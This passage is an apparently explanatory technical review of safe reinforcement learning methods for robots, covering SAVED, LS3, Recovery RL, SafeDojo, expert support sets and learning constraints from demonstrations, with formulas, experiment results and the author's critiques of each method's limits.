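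A mission-wide limit on risk is hard to plan with because the risks at different steps are connected. An expected cost is a sum, so a program can work backwards from the last step and deal with one step at a time. But a robot that is inside an obstacle at step 5 will probably still be there at step 6, so adding the two risks counts the same mistake twice. The sum is still an upper bound on the total risk, so a designer who wants at most a 20 per cent risk over 30 steps could allow each step two-thirds of one per cent. The controller might then be much more cautious than necessary.

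Wang and Gros knew of no MPC method with random disturbances that explicitly guaranteed a mission-wide limit. An earlier attempt, *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021), shows that a plan meeting the limit remains available throughout the run, but only in expectation. Wang and Gros show that an exact solution exists if the planner tracks an additional quantity, but this quantity is a function, which makes the computation much harder. They tried it on a one-dimensional linear example. All of this work assumes the dynamics are known, so it would not by itself give SAVED a guarantee.

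### Navigation round obstacles

Thananjeyan first tested SAVED on a simulated point mass that had to reach a circle of radius 1 at the origin. Its state had two numbers for position and two for velocity, and random noise disturbed its motion. The demonstrations followed a deliberately poor route for the first half, then headed for the goal more efficiently. SAVED planned 15 steps ahead with $\alpha=3$, and used $\beta=1$ in the three tasks with obstacles.

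| Task | Demonstrations | Their average cost | Soft actor-critic's best cost after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long open route | 50 | 73.9 | 23.7 |
| Large obstacle in the way | 50 | 67.9 | 21 |
| Obstacle with a narrow channel through it | 50 | 67.9 | 17.3 |
| Obstacle round the goal with a small entrance | 100 | 78.3 | 23.7 |

SAVED violated no constraints on any of the four tasks. Within 100 runs, it reached costs that Thananjeyan calls comparable to those in the last column, which soft actor-critic took 10,000 runs to reach with the same demonstrations. A version of PETS that used straight-line distance as a dense cost found better routes on the open and channel tasks, but SAVED learned faster where the large obstacle blocked the way or surrounded the goal.

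Given the same simple cost function as SAVED, plain PETS and two methods without a dynamics model mostly respected the constraints but never finished a task in the first 100 runs. A low number of violations therefore means little by itself, because a point mass can avoid hitting the obstacle by never going near it. Copying the demonstrations directly was reliable but did not make the runs faster.

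To see what the safe set contributed, Thananjeyan removed only the density constraint from SAVED. This version could complete the tasks but succeeded much less often, especially in the tasks with obstacles. It still tested every plan with the safety function, so the comparison mainly shows that the safe set helps the robot finish. One likely reason is that, without the safe set, the planner can choose plans that end where the value function has no data and happens to predict a low cost.

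### Two robot tasks without obstacles

Thananjeyan also tried two standard simulated tasks that had no constraints. In the reacher task, a seven-jointed arm had to bring its tip within five centimetres of a fixed point. SAVED learned faster than the other methods, but removing the safe set did not change its performance. Thananjeyan thinks this is because the task is very simple. The setting of $\alpha=15$ may also have contributed. If the joint angles were in radians, a full turn is only about 6.3, so the balls around the logged states may have covered most places the arm could go.

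The safe set did make learning much more stable in a pick-and-place task, with $\alpha=0.05$. In this task, a robot had to lift a block and carry it to a target. Thananjeyan made the task easier by automating the gripper, because the cross-entropy method draws each command from a distribution with a single peak, and a gripper that should be either open or closed needs a distribution with two.

On both tasks, the methods without a dynamics model needed far more runs than SAVED, but Thananjeyan reports that they eventually did better. On pick and place, they reduced the cost from 34.4 in the demonstrations to 6 over 10,000 runs. SAVED's advantage is in the early runs, which matter most on a physical machine that can break.

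### Tying a surgical knot

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. One arm wrapped a thread around the other, which then gripped the end and pulled it through. SAVED controlled only the wrapping arm, and the second arm followed a hand-written program. The robot planned 10 steps ahead and could move at most one centimetre per step.

Thananjeyan gives the average cost of the 100 knot-tying demonstrations as 34.4. He gives the same two numbers for the pick-and-place demonstrations, which could be a copying error, but Thananjeyan and colleagues' project page also lists a cost of 34 for the knot-tying demonstrations.

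SAVED succeeded in over 75 per cent of its first 50 runs, which took about an hour, while the other methods succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent. PETS rarely broke the constraint but almost never tied the knot, and soft actor-critic broke the constraint in almost every run. After training, SAVED tied the knot in 20 out of 20 trials at an average cost of 21.9, about a third less than the demonstrations. Twenty successes in a row are good evidence that the robot had learned the task, but its failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

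The robot occasionally violated the constraint during training, which is unsurprising with $\beta=0.8$ and its imprecise arms. The constraint required the arm to stay within a one-centimetre tube around the demonstrated paths, because Thananjeyan wanted to preserve the properties of those paths that made the knot work. It did not describe any particular danger, so leaving the tube might spoil the knot or bring the arms together, or it might do no harm. Since one step could be as long as a centimetre, a single badly predicted move could break the constraint.

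This makes the knot a weaker test of the argument for hand-written constraints than it first appears. The rule was short and easy to compute, but it was based on the demonstrations and only let the robot repeat the same motion faster and more smoothly. The navigation tasks are a better test because their safety function described actual obstacles and the robot could look for new routes around them. However, they were simulations with only four numbers in the state.

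### Where the method stops working

SAVED's density model suits states with few dimensions. Thananjeyan puts the limit for his tasks at fewer than 17 dimensions, and the reacher task is already close to it, with seven joint angles, seven speeds and the position of the goal. In a larger space, any given state tends to be far from every logged one, so the designer must choose between a large $\alpha$, which accepts doubtful states, and a small one, which rejects almost everything new. The test also gets slower as the log grows, because the program has to compare each predicted state with the logged ones.

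The log and the value function are specific to one task. If the goal moves, the recorded costs no longer apply, and the safe set contains states from which the robot reached the old goal. A robot that starts somewhere unfamiliar may be unable to get back to the safe set within its planning horizon. Thananjeyan left more varied starts and goals, and guarantees of safety, to later work. The search before every action also makes it hard to control machines that need many commands per second.

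The hand-written function also has to work on predictions. This is easy when a prediction contains the gripper's position in metres. When the robot has only a camera, its model may predict a blurred image or a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and it is even harder to write a rule for those than one for real images.

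## Learning the safety function from labelled images: LS3

SAVED's hand-written safety function needs coordinates, which a camera does not supply. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network on recorded images, each labelled as a violation or not. The network learns to extend these labels to situations that nobody has labelled.

The case for this approach is that people can often recognise a violation they could not define. In one test, Wilcox and colleagues had a robot pull a cable past an obstacle. Anyone looking at the image can tell whether the two are touching, but a formula would need the shape of the whole cable, which changes with every movement. The drawback is that the designer gives up a rule that an engineer can read and adjust.

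SAVED's density model does not work on images either, because the pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures is a poor measure of how different the situations they show are. LS3 therefore uses a classifier for the safe set too.

### Planning in 32 numbers

LS3 shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers. A network called an *encoder* compresses these to a latent state $z$ of 32 numbers. Another network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture $s$ from $z$, and the program trains the pair together by minimising

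$$\lVert f_{\text{dec}}(z)-s\rVert^{2}+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(z\mid s)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The first term measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original. The encoder outputs a probability distribution from which the program draws $z$, and the second term penalises distributions far from a standard normal. With $\beta$ set to one millionth, the first term matters far more. Wilcox and colleagues found that using more or fewer than 32 numbers in $z$ made little difference.

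This training favours an accurate picture, whether or not the accurate parts matter for safety. The gap between a cable and an obstacle may cover only a few pixels, so an encoder can blur it with little increase in training error. The encoder also learns only from data recorded in advance. The other networks keep learning while the robot works, but can use only the information the encoder has kept. The program has to combine several consecutive frames on tasks where speed matters, because a single picture does not show speed.

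The dynamics model is the same kind of ensemble that SAVED uses, except that it predicts the next latent state instead of coordinates. Other networks take a latent state and estimate whether the robot has reached the goal, how much reward is still to come, whether the state belongs to the safe set, and whether it is forbidden. The planner uses these estimates without converting predictions back into images.

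### Scoring states by past success

The safe-set classifier, $f_S$, gives each latent state a score between 0 and 1. States from runs that reached the goal are the positive examples, and all other recorded states are the negative ones.

Simple labels of this kind are unfair to runs that go wrong late. Suppose the arm from the earlier example sets out on a new path through states A, B and C, joins the demonstrated arc at D, and hits the post much later. Because the run failed, all four states would count as negative examples, even though the arm was doing well when it passed through them. LS3 instead trains the score of each state towards the target

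$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}_S(s_t),\ \gamma_S\,f_S(z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_S(s_t)$ is 1 if the state comes from a successful run and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_S$ is a discount below 1. A state in a failed run can therefore earn a high score if the next state has one.

Take a discount of 0.9, and suppose that earlier successes have brought the score of states like D to 1. The targets for the states before it are then

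$$C:\ 0.9\times 1=0.9,\qquad B:\ 0.9\times 0.9=0.81,\qquad A:\ 0.9\times 0.81=0.729.$$

On most tasks LS3 starts with a cut-off of 0.8, so B and C would be in the safe set and A would not. After a violation, the simulator freezes everything until time runs out, so each frozen state leads only to itself. Its target is therefore always 0.9 times its own score, and repeated training pushes the score towards zero.

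The recursive target also helps in places where both successful and failed runs have been. Let $p$ be the share of visits to some region that belong to successful runs. If neighbouring states there have about the same score $q$, training settles where

$$q=p+(1-p)\,\gamma_S\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p}{1-\gamma_S(1-p)}.$$

If half the visits to a region belong to successful runs, simple labels would give it a score of 0.5, while a discount of 0.9 gives 0.91. The discount makes the safe set less sensitive to later failures with other causes, but also slower to respond when the region itself contributes to the failures.

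Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 for block pushing and cable routing, but 0.3 for their two simpler tasks. At 0.3, a state one step away from certain success scores only 0.3, well below the initial cut-off, so the recursion adds much less. Removing the recursion hardly changed the results on the simplest task, but it made the robot much worse at pushing blocks.

### A separate classifier for violations

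LS3's safety classifier, $f_C$, estimates the probability that a state is forbidden. It learns from recorded violations and from all the states without a violation, including those in failed runs. It has to be separate from the safe-set classifier because a run can fail by running out of time even though every state in it is allowed.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only states that are already forbidden. It would miss states like the one in the earlier braking example, which was still allowed even though the gripper could no longer stop in time. LS3 has to catch such cases by looking a few steps ahead and requiring each plan to end in the safe set.

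Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a network to estimate this longer-term risk directly. Their safety critic scores an action $u_t$ in a state $x_t$ by

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(x_t,u_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(x_{t+1},u_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a forbidden state and 0 for an allowed one. A task policy pursues the reward, but whenever its proposed action has a score above a limit $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. In simulation, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best earlier method. On a real surgical robot with a camera it was three times better. Unlike LS3, Recovery RL does not require successful demonstrations, because its limit on exploration depends only on predicted violations.

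### The two planning constraints

At each step LS3 searches for the actions that maximise the predicted reward plus the value of the final state, subject to

$$\hat P\big(f_S(z_{t+H})\ge\delta_S\big)\ge 1-\delta_S,\qquad \hat P\big(z_{t+i}\in\mathcal{Z}_C\big)\le\delta_C\ \text{ for } i=0,\ldots,H-1.$$

$\mathcal{Z}_C$ is the set of latent states that correspond to forbidden images, according to the safety classifier. As in SAVED, one condition limits where a plan may end and the other limits the states it may pass through. The program estimates the probabilities in both conditions by simulating each action sequence 20 times.

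The formula uses $\delta_S$ both as the cut-off for a score and to set the required probability. Taken literally, a cut-off of 0.8 means that only 20 per cent of the simulations have to end in the safe set. If no plan meets the condition, the program multiplies $\delta_S$ by 0.8 and searches again. With the discount of 0.9, lowering $\delta_S$ from 0.8 to 0.64 allows states up to four steps from certain success instead of two.

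In LMPC, the earlier run always supplied a valid plan, so the controller never had to relax its conditions. LS3 has no such plan to fall back on. It keeps $\delta_C$ fixed at 0.2, but it enforces both constraints by subtracting a large penalty from the score of any plan that breaks them, so if every plan it tries breaks a constraint, it still acts on one of them.

LS3's limit on violations is also looser than SAVED's, though both are 20 per cent. SAVED rejects a plan if more than 20 per cent of its simulations enter a forbidden state at any point. LS3's formula applies the limit to each step separately, so four of 20 simulations can be in a forbidden state at each step. In a five-step plan, the formula checks four future states and leaves the last one to the safe-set condition. If different simulations entered a forbidden state at each of those four steps, the plan could pass with violations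 in 16 of the 20.

On the navigation task, the planner searches 1,000 action sequences in each of five rounds and simulates each sequence 20 times for five steps, so it predicts 500,000 states before making a single move. On the cable task, it predicts a million. No person could judge so many states, which is the practical reason for training a classifier. But a search this large can also find states where the classifier is wrong. Wilcox and colleagues report that when the cut-off for the safe set was too high, the planner exploited errors in the classifier's scores and performance fell.

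On block pushing, three-step plans worked best. With longer plans, errors in the dynamics model built up until the robot could no longer finish the task reliably. With one-step plans, the robot learned quickly but then stopped improving.

### What people still have to supply

LS3 still needs a safety function in the real environment, because each new state must be labelled as allowed or not after every real step. A simulator can do this easily because it has the position of every object. For the cable, Wilcox and colleagues wrote a check based on colour, which worked because the cable was red, the obstacle blue and the target green. So a hand-written rule supplied the labels there too, and the classifier extended them to predicted latent states. In a kitchen without colour-coded hazards, people would have to label images themselves or fit a sensor that detects contact.

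The program also needs recorded runs before it can start:

| Task | Successful demonstrations | Other recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 50 | 50 with violations |
| Reaching | 50 | 50 with violations, 100 short random runs |
| Block pushing | 500 | 300 random or with violations |
| Cable routing | 420 | 150 random |

Hand-built controllers produced many of these runs. To produce a violation in the navigation task, the program placed a point at random, moved it in a random direction for 15 steps and then steered it straight at the obstacle. In the random cable runs, the robot followed a demonstration for a while and then made random movements until time ran out.

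### Results on three simulated tasks

In the navigation task a point had to travel round a large obstacle. In the reaching task an arm with two joints had to bring its tip to a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the pushing task a robot had to move three blocks a certain distance across a table without pushing any of them off. Wilcox and colleagues repeated the training ten times on each task and counted every run during learning:

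| Task | Success, LS3 | Success without the safe set | Violations, LS3 | Violations without the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Block pushing | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The safe set improved success on every task. It also more than halved violations in reaching, although the safety classifier was active in both versions. In pushing, the difference in violations is small enough to be due to chance. LS3 learned each task within about 250 runs, and a violation rate of 10.7 per cent over 250 runs means about 27 accidents. That may be acceptable when a robot works with wooden blocks, but not when it works near people.

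The main comparison was a version of soft actor-critic that first copied the demonstrations and then learned by trial and error, with a penalty for violations. It eventually earned rewards similar to LS3's but needed many more runs. On block pushing, it succeeded less often than LS3 during training (42.5 per cent of runs against 64.8) but also violated the constraint less often (3.3 per cent against 10.7).

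Wilcox and colleagues explain that the weaker learner spent much less time near the danger. A robot has to push the blocks to succeed, but one that hardly touches them will not push them off the table. A violation freezes the task, so the runs divide roughly into successes, violations and runs in which time ran out. Time ran out in about 54 per cent of soft actor-critic's runs and 25 per cent of LS3's, which supports this explanation.

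This is probably only part of the explanation, since soft actor-critic still moved all three blocks to their goals in more than 40% of its runs. LS3 had about 17 violations for every 100 successes and soft actor-critic about 8, so LS3 did worse even relative to its number of successes. Its tolerance for predicted violations is another likely cause, since violations generally became rarer when Wilcox and colleagues lowered $\delta_C$ on this task.

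They also combined soft actor-critic with Recovery RL. In reaching, this barely changed the violation rate, which was 14.2 per cent with Recovery RL and 14.6 per cent without it. This may be because they used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.55$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.7$. By the formula above, a violation that is certain to happen one step ahead then scores only 0.55, which is below the limit, so the recovery policy would take over at the last moment, if at all. For pushing they used 0.75 and 0.7, which gives the recovery policy one step's warning. They chose the best-performing of three or four settings for each simulated task, but the comparison is still a weak test of how safe Recovery RL can be.

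### Routing a cable on a real robot

In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot held one end of a red cable and had to bring it to a green target without letting the cable or the arm hit a blue obstacle. The demonstrations took a long route that stayed well clear of the obstacle.

Wilcox and colleagues trained each method three times. LS3 soon found quicker routes than those in the demonstrations. The two comparison methods, soft actor-critic with and without Recovery RL, failed to learn the task and also violated the constraint more often than LS3. A robot that is bad at this task can still violate the constraint, because a random movement can easily drag the cable into the obstacle.

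The result shows that LS3 can control a real object whose shape is hard to model. But the images were easier to interpret than they would be in most workplaces, because the props were coloured and the cable had already been separated from the background before the program received the images. Three repetitions are also too few to tell us much about rare accidents.

### How failures can shrink the safe set

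LS3 started with 50 demonstrations for navigation and 500 for block pushing. Quessy and colleagues (2025) studied how the quantity and quality of such starting data affect what a safe learner can achieve later in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*. They focused on tasks with large goal regions and few or no demonstrations, and concluded that agents need enough demonstrations to learn the best safe policies.

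The way LS3 trains its safe set suggests one reason why too few demonstrations could hinder learning. A learner with few demonstrations is likely to fail often at first, and each failed run adds negative examples along its route. Suppose 100 failed runs cross a region that every demonstration also crossed. With 100 demonstrations, half the runs through that region are successes, but with 25 demonstrations only 20 per cent are. By the formula above, with a discount of 0.9, the region would score 0.91 with 100 demonstrations and 0.71 with 25. The lower score is below the initial cut-off of 0.8. As scores fall, the planner has fewer places where a plan may end, so the robot may venture less far. It could then fail to reach the goal again, which would add more negative examples. In the worst case, the robot would stay near the start without breaking any constraints or learning anything.

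Quessy and colleagues propose an approach they call *optimistic forgetting* for learners with limited data. In a method like LS3, discarding some failed runs could conceivably prevent the loop, because those runs would no longer lower the scores of states that earlier successes passed through.

Discarding failures could make the robot less safe, because they also carry information. If the robot once got from a certain state to the goal by luck and has since failed from there five times, a learner that discards the five failures will overestimate the chance of success from that state. The risk is smaller if the learner removes failures only from the training data for the safe set, because the safety classifier can still learn from every recorded violation. If it removes them everywhere, the robot may repeat accidents it has already had.

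### Gathering data without a teacher

Demonstrations take time to collect. For LS3's cable task, somebody had to build a controller that could already do the task and then run it 420 times. Quessy and colleagues argue that neither hand-built controllers nor human demonstrations will scale to more complex tasks, and they tried to do without either.

They used unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores to produce varied behaviour instead of completing a set task. They then used its recorded runs as the starting data for the safe learner. They concluded that such data has to balance diversity against optimality. Varied runs are of little use to a method like LS3 if none reaches the goal, because the safe set would then contain no route to it.

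Even where this works, the exploring agent has to make mistakes. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine the method would move the dangerous trial and error to a stage before the safe learner starts.

### Who bears the harm of deliberate violations

The same difficulty arises when people collect violations on purpose. For Recovery RL's navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent in different places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated robot had to lift a red block from among others without toppling any. They guided the gripper to the block, then added random noise to its movements so that it was likely to knock something over.

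They argue that such violations are preferable to uncontrolled ones because people can supervise them. An engineer can choose a slow speed and a cheap obstacle, and stand next to the emergency stop. The recordings do not have to come from the task the robot will learn, so several tasks can share them. A small number of recordings may also be enough. On the red-block task, Recovery RL normally started with 20,000 recorded steps but still did well with 1,000. With fewer, or without any training before the robot started exploring, its performance dropped sharply.

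Engineers will naturally stage the accidents that are easy to think of, so the training data may leave out others that a learner finds. The recovery policy can also fail after the critic has correctly predicted danger. On most of their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They suggest that the prediction could still be useful for calling in a human supervisor.

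In a laboratory, the people who decide to stage accidents are mostly the ones who deal with the consequences. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. Somebody then has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can continue. On a road or in a hospital, the accidents would harm other people, who have not agreed to this. It would be unacceptable to collect 50 examples of a car hitting a pedestrian, however closely the process was supervised.

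### Moving the collisions into simulation

Newer work looks for examples of violations that harm nobody. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a safety classifier for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. For each of four groups of simulated tasks, it used 750 runs with a collision and 750 without. For the real robot, it added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task but no recordings of accidents.

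*SafeDojo* takes a large video model and trains it to predict the images that follow a robot's actions. A safety classifier uses the current latent state and the next eight actions to estimate the probability of a collision at each step. *SafeDojo* then trains the robot's policy in predicted video, increasing the penalty for risk whenever the average predicted risk exceeds a set budget. LS3 searches for a plan before each move, whereas *SafeDojo* uses predictions to train the policy in advance.

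On simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target, the robot finished without a collision in 53 per cent of runs, against 45 per cent for the best earlier method. With obstacles in new positions, the two were almost equal. *SafeDojo* can also be compared with AEGIS, which uses a hand-specified safety rule to correct the robot's actions from the geometry of the scene. As in block pushing, the robot that had fewer accidents also completed less of its work. Averaged over the 16 tasks with nearby obstacles, AEGIS avoided collisions in about 82 per cent of runs but completed only 32 per cent, while *SafeDojo* avoided collisions in about 73 per cent and completed 65 per cent.

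The results on real robots were better. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the robot completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching a box in its way. A similar method with no safety constraint completed 33 but touched the box in 22 of those. There were only ten trials per task, and a cardboard box is a mild hazard, but the comparison suggests that a classifier can learn something useful about real collisions from simulated ones.

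This works only for accidents that a simulator can reproduce. *SafeDojo* labels contact as either present or absent, so a light brush against a glass counts the same as a blow that breaks it, and a near miss counts as safe. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans from images, replaces yes-or-no answers with a learned score that is higher for safer latent states. It plans with a robust form of MPC that accounts for the range of states the robot might reach.

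## Letting demonstrations alone mark what is allowed

SAVED uses a written rule to define a violation, and LS3 uses labelled examples. Demonstrations alone may contain enough information to make both unnecessary. A person who steers the robot arm in a wide arc around the post has a reason for not going straight, and a program might be able to learn from the detour without anyone writing down the reason or staging a collision. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, add that experts often cannot state their constraints, because the constraints are part of their skill.

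A program can keep the learner in states that the expert visited. Alternatively, it can infer which constraint would explain the expert's behaviour and let the learner go anywhere that constraint permits. The second approach allows more improvement, but it requires assumptions about what the expert was trying to do.

### Stopping the learner outside the expert's states

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) let an ordinary reinforcement learner explore, but end the run as soon as it leaves a *support set*, the states that an expert tends to visit. A supervisor can end the run with an emergency-stop button, or a program can do it automatically using recordings of the expert. The recordings need to show only the expert's states, not its actions, so video may be enough.

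For each state, the program counts the share of the recorded runs that visited it. It then removes the states with the lowest shares, as many as it can before the removed shares add up to more than a chosen allowance $\xi$. The states that remain form the support set $\hat S$. If $P(x'\mid x,u)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to $x'$ after action $u$, the learner faces a modified problem with

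$$\hat P(x'\mid x,u)=P(x'\mid x,u)\ \text{ for } x'\in\hat S,\qquad \hat P(x_{\text{end}}\mid x,u)=\sum_{x'\notin\hat S}P(x'\mid x,u).$$

The learner receives the usual reward for moves within $\hat S$ and nothing once it reaches $x_{\text{end}}$, where it stays until the run ends. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on this problem without changes.

Losing all further reward is a penalty only because Ainsworth and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. In Thananjeyan's tasks, where every step spent away from the target gives a reward of −1, ending early would spare the learner further penalties, so it would learn to leave the support set as fast as possible. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a large penalty for ending early.

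If the support set contains every state the expert might visit, the best policy in the modified problem earns at least as much as the expert. The expert's own policy never triggers the stop, so it is still available and earns what it always did. If the program has removed some of these states, let $h(x)$ be the probability that the expert visits $x$ during a run of $T$ steps. Then the best policy in the modified problem, $\hat\pi^*$, satisfies

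$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi^{*})\le T\sum_{x\notin\hat S}h(x),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The expert would lose reward only in runs that visit a removed state. The chance of such a run is at most the sum on the right, and the most that one run can lose is $T$. With runs of 100 steps and removed probabilities that add up to 0.05, the loss is at most 5 points out of a possible 100.

The program has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations, $n$. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most $(\xi+\epsilon)T$ with probability at least $1-|S|e^{-2\epsilon^2n/|S|^2}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The bound is very loose. For 100 states, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 3.8 million demonstrations. In their experiment on a small grid world, ten were enough (LS3 always started with at least 50).

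The ground in that grid world is slippery, so a command to go left moves the agent up, left or down with equal probability. The world also has holes that are very hard to get out of. When the program removed the half of the states the expert was least likely to visit, two standard algorithms learned much faster and lost little of their final reward. The expert's skill also made little difference. The learner takes only a set of states from the expert, so it can choose better actions in them than the expert did.

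Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two tasks with continuous states, and trained each learner 48 times. In one, the learner had to balance a pole. Without the stops, it began by spinning the pole as fast as it could. In the other, it had to make a simulated animal run, but many learners flipped the animal over and scooted along instead. With the stops, learning was faster and more reliable on both tasks.

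Ainsworth and colleagues designed these experiments to speed up learning and do not report how often the learners did anything harmful. In the continuous tasks, the "expert" was the best policy from earlier training without stops, so unrestricted exploration had already taken place.

### Why the stop can come too late

This rule prevents the learner from taking a shortcut through new states. On the earlier grid with one forbidden cell, its path stays at 8 steps instead of dropping to 6.

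The stop also comes only after the learner has left the support set, so its value depends on what lies just outside. On the grid, the forbidden cell is two moves from the nearest cell the demonstrator visited, so the stop always comes before the learner reaches it. A 6-step demonstration would have passed right next to the forbidden cell, and the learner could have entered that cell before the stop. Roundabout demonstrations therefore give more protection than efficient ones. On a physical machine, momentum can also make the stop come too late, as in the earlier braking example.

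The shape of the support set can also cause problems. For the continuous tasks, Ainsworth and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest value of each quantity in the state and allowed every state within those ranges. On the grid, a box drawn this way around the demonstration would include the forbidden cell. They suggest estimating the density of the expert's states instead, which is close to what SAVED does at the end of each plan.

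The rule also does not push the learner towards the goal, since a robot that never moves from its starting point never leaves the support set. Ainsworth and colleagues propose using a separate support set for each time step, or ending the run when the learner has visited a state more often than the expert did.

### Inferring what the expert was avoiding

If a quicker path was available and the expert did not take it, something may have ruled it out. Control engineers make this precise with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem under mild assumptions. Suppose the expert maximises a known reward $r$ subject to an unknown constraint $c\le 0$. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics, the conditions at each step are

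$$-\nabla r+\lambda\nabla c=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda c=0.$$

Where the expert could gain by moving slightly in some direction, $\nabla r$ is not zero, so $\lambda$ must be positive and $c$ must be zero, which means the expert is on the boundary. The path of a gripper that slides around the post at a distance of exactly five centimetres therefore shows where the boundary is.

Usually many constraints fit the same demonstration. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, give the example of a box-shaped obstacle whose near sides are known from a demonstration and two other safe states, while the positions of its far sides are uncertain. A planner that must guarantee safety can use only the states that every remaining candidate constraint allows. They point out that this region can be tiny or disconnected,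 leaving the robot with no route to a new goal that is guaranteed to be safe. To prevent this for a robot arm in a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to go right up to every obstacle in the room.

Chou and colleagues therefore give up certainty and assign probabilities to the candidate constraints. They start from a prior belief, discard every constraint under which the demonstrations would not have been locally optimal, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The planner then looks for a route that is safe with a chosen probability, and the program updates the belief as the robot learns more along the way. They report that this method was safer and more efficient than the alternatives they tried on a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor. But the robot may now enter places that could be forbidden, and the risk it calculates depends on the prior.

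### Mixing safe policies

A program often does not know the reward either. Drivers at a crossroads want to go to different places at different speeds, but they all follow the same rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can learn those rules from the drivers without knowing what any of them wanted.

Their method, CoCoRL, requires a designer to choose *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each state and action. Let $\mathbf f(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature over a run with policy $\pi$. The method assumes that every constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals,

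$$\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)\le\xi_j,$$

with unknown weights $\phi_j$ and an unknown limit $\xi_j$. If two policies satisfy this, then so does any mixture of them, because for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

$$\phi_j\cdot\big(\lambda\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\mathbf f(\pi_2)\big)=\lambda\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_2)\le\xi_j.$$

The program takes the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals and accepts a new policy if its totals lie inside.

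For example, ignore the discount and suppose the features record whether the car is speeding and whether it is too close to the car in front. One driver speeds for 4 seconds and keeps her distance, so her totals are $(4,0)$. Another never speeds but follows too closely for 6 seconds, so his are $(0,6)$. A policy with totals of $(2,3)$ lies halfway between them and is safe if both drivers are. A policy that never speeds or follows too closely has totals of $(0,0)$, which lie outside the hull, so the program rejects it. People know that less speeding is safer, but no one could infer this from the two demonstrations alone. Adding a third driver with totals of $(0,0)$ would bring the policy into the hull.

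In LMPC, filling in the space between logged states could make a forbidden state count as safe. CoCoRL avoids this because it averages feature totals over whole runs. A robot that passes the post on the left half of the time and on the right the other half never goes through the middle. But the features must distinguish this mixture from driving straight into the post. If the only feature were the robot's sideways position, both would have the same total. The guarantee does not cover that case, since no weighted sum of sideways position measures collisions.

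Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull satisfies the constraints, even if the demonstrators drove inefficiently, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without more information. If the demonstrators were also optimal, or nearly so, for sufficiently varied rewards, the best policy in the hull eventually matches the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulate. When the totals are estimated from a finite number of runs, the safety guarantee holds with high probability, up to a small error. As with ActSafe, the limits apply only to expected totals.

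They compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. On 100-cell grids with limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells, CoCoRL always produced safe policies and the inverse methods did not. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. After learning from cars turning left and right, it could also drive straight on safely. The inverse methods usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. When CoCoRL's optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward.

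The driving features included indicators for crashing and for leaving the street, so someone had already written the part of the safety function that detects accidents. The program only had to infer how much of each feature was acceptable. If it had only camera images, the method would first need to learn suitable features, which Lindner and colleagues leave to future work.

### Networks that learn the constraint

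*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses a neural network for the constraint, so that nobody has to choose its form. In the version that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, a learner first looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest known reward. A classifier then learns to separate its states from the expert's:

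$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c).$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ scores under the candidate constraint $c$. The learner trains again under the new constraint, and the two steps repeat. In the example of the arm and the post, the first policy would move the arm straight through the post. The classifier would mark the states there as forbidden, and a later policy would move the arm around them.

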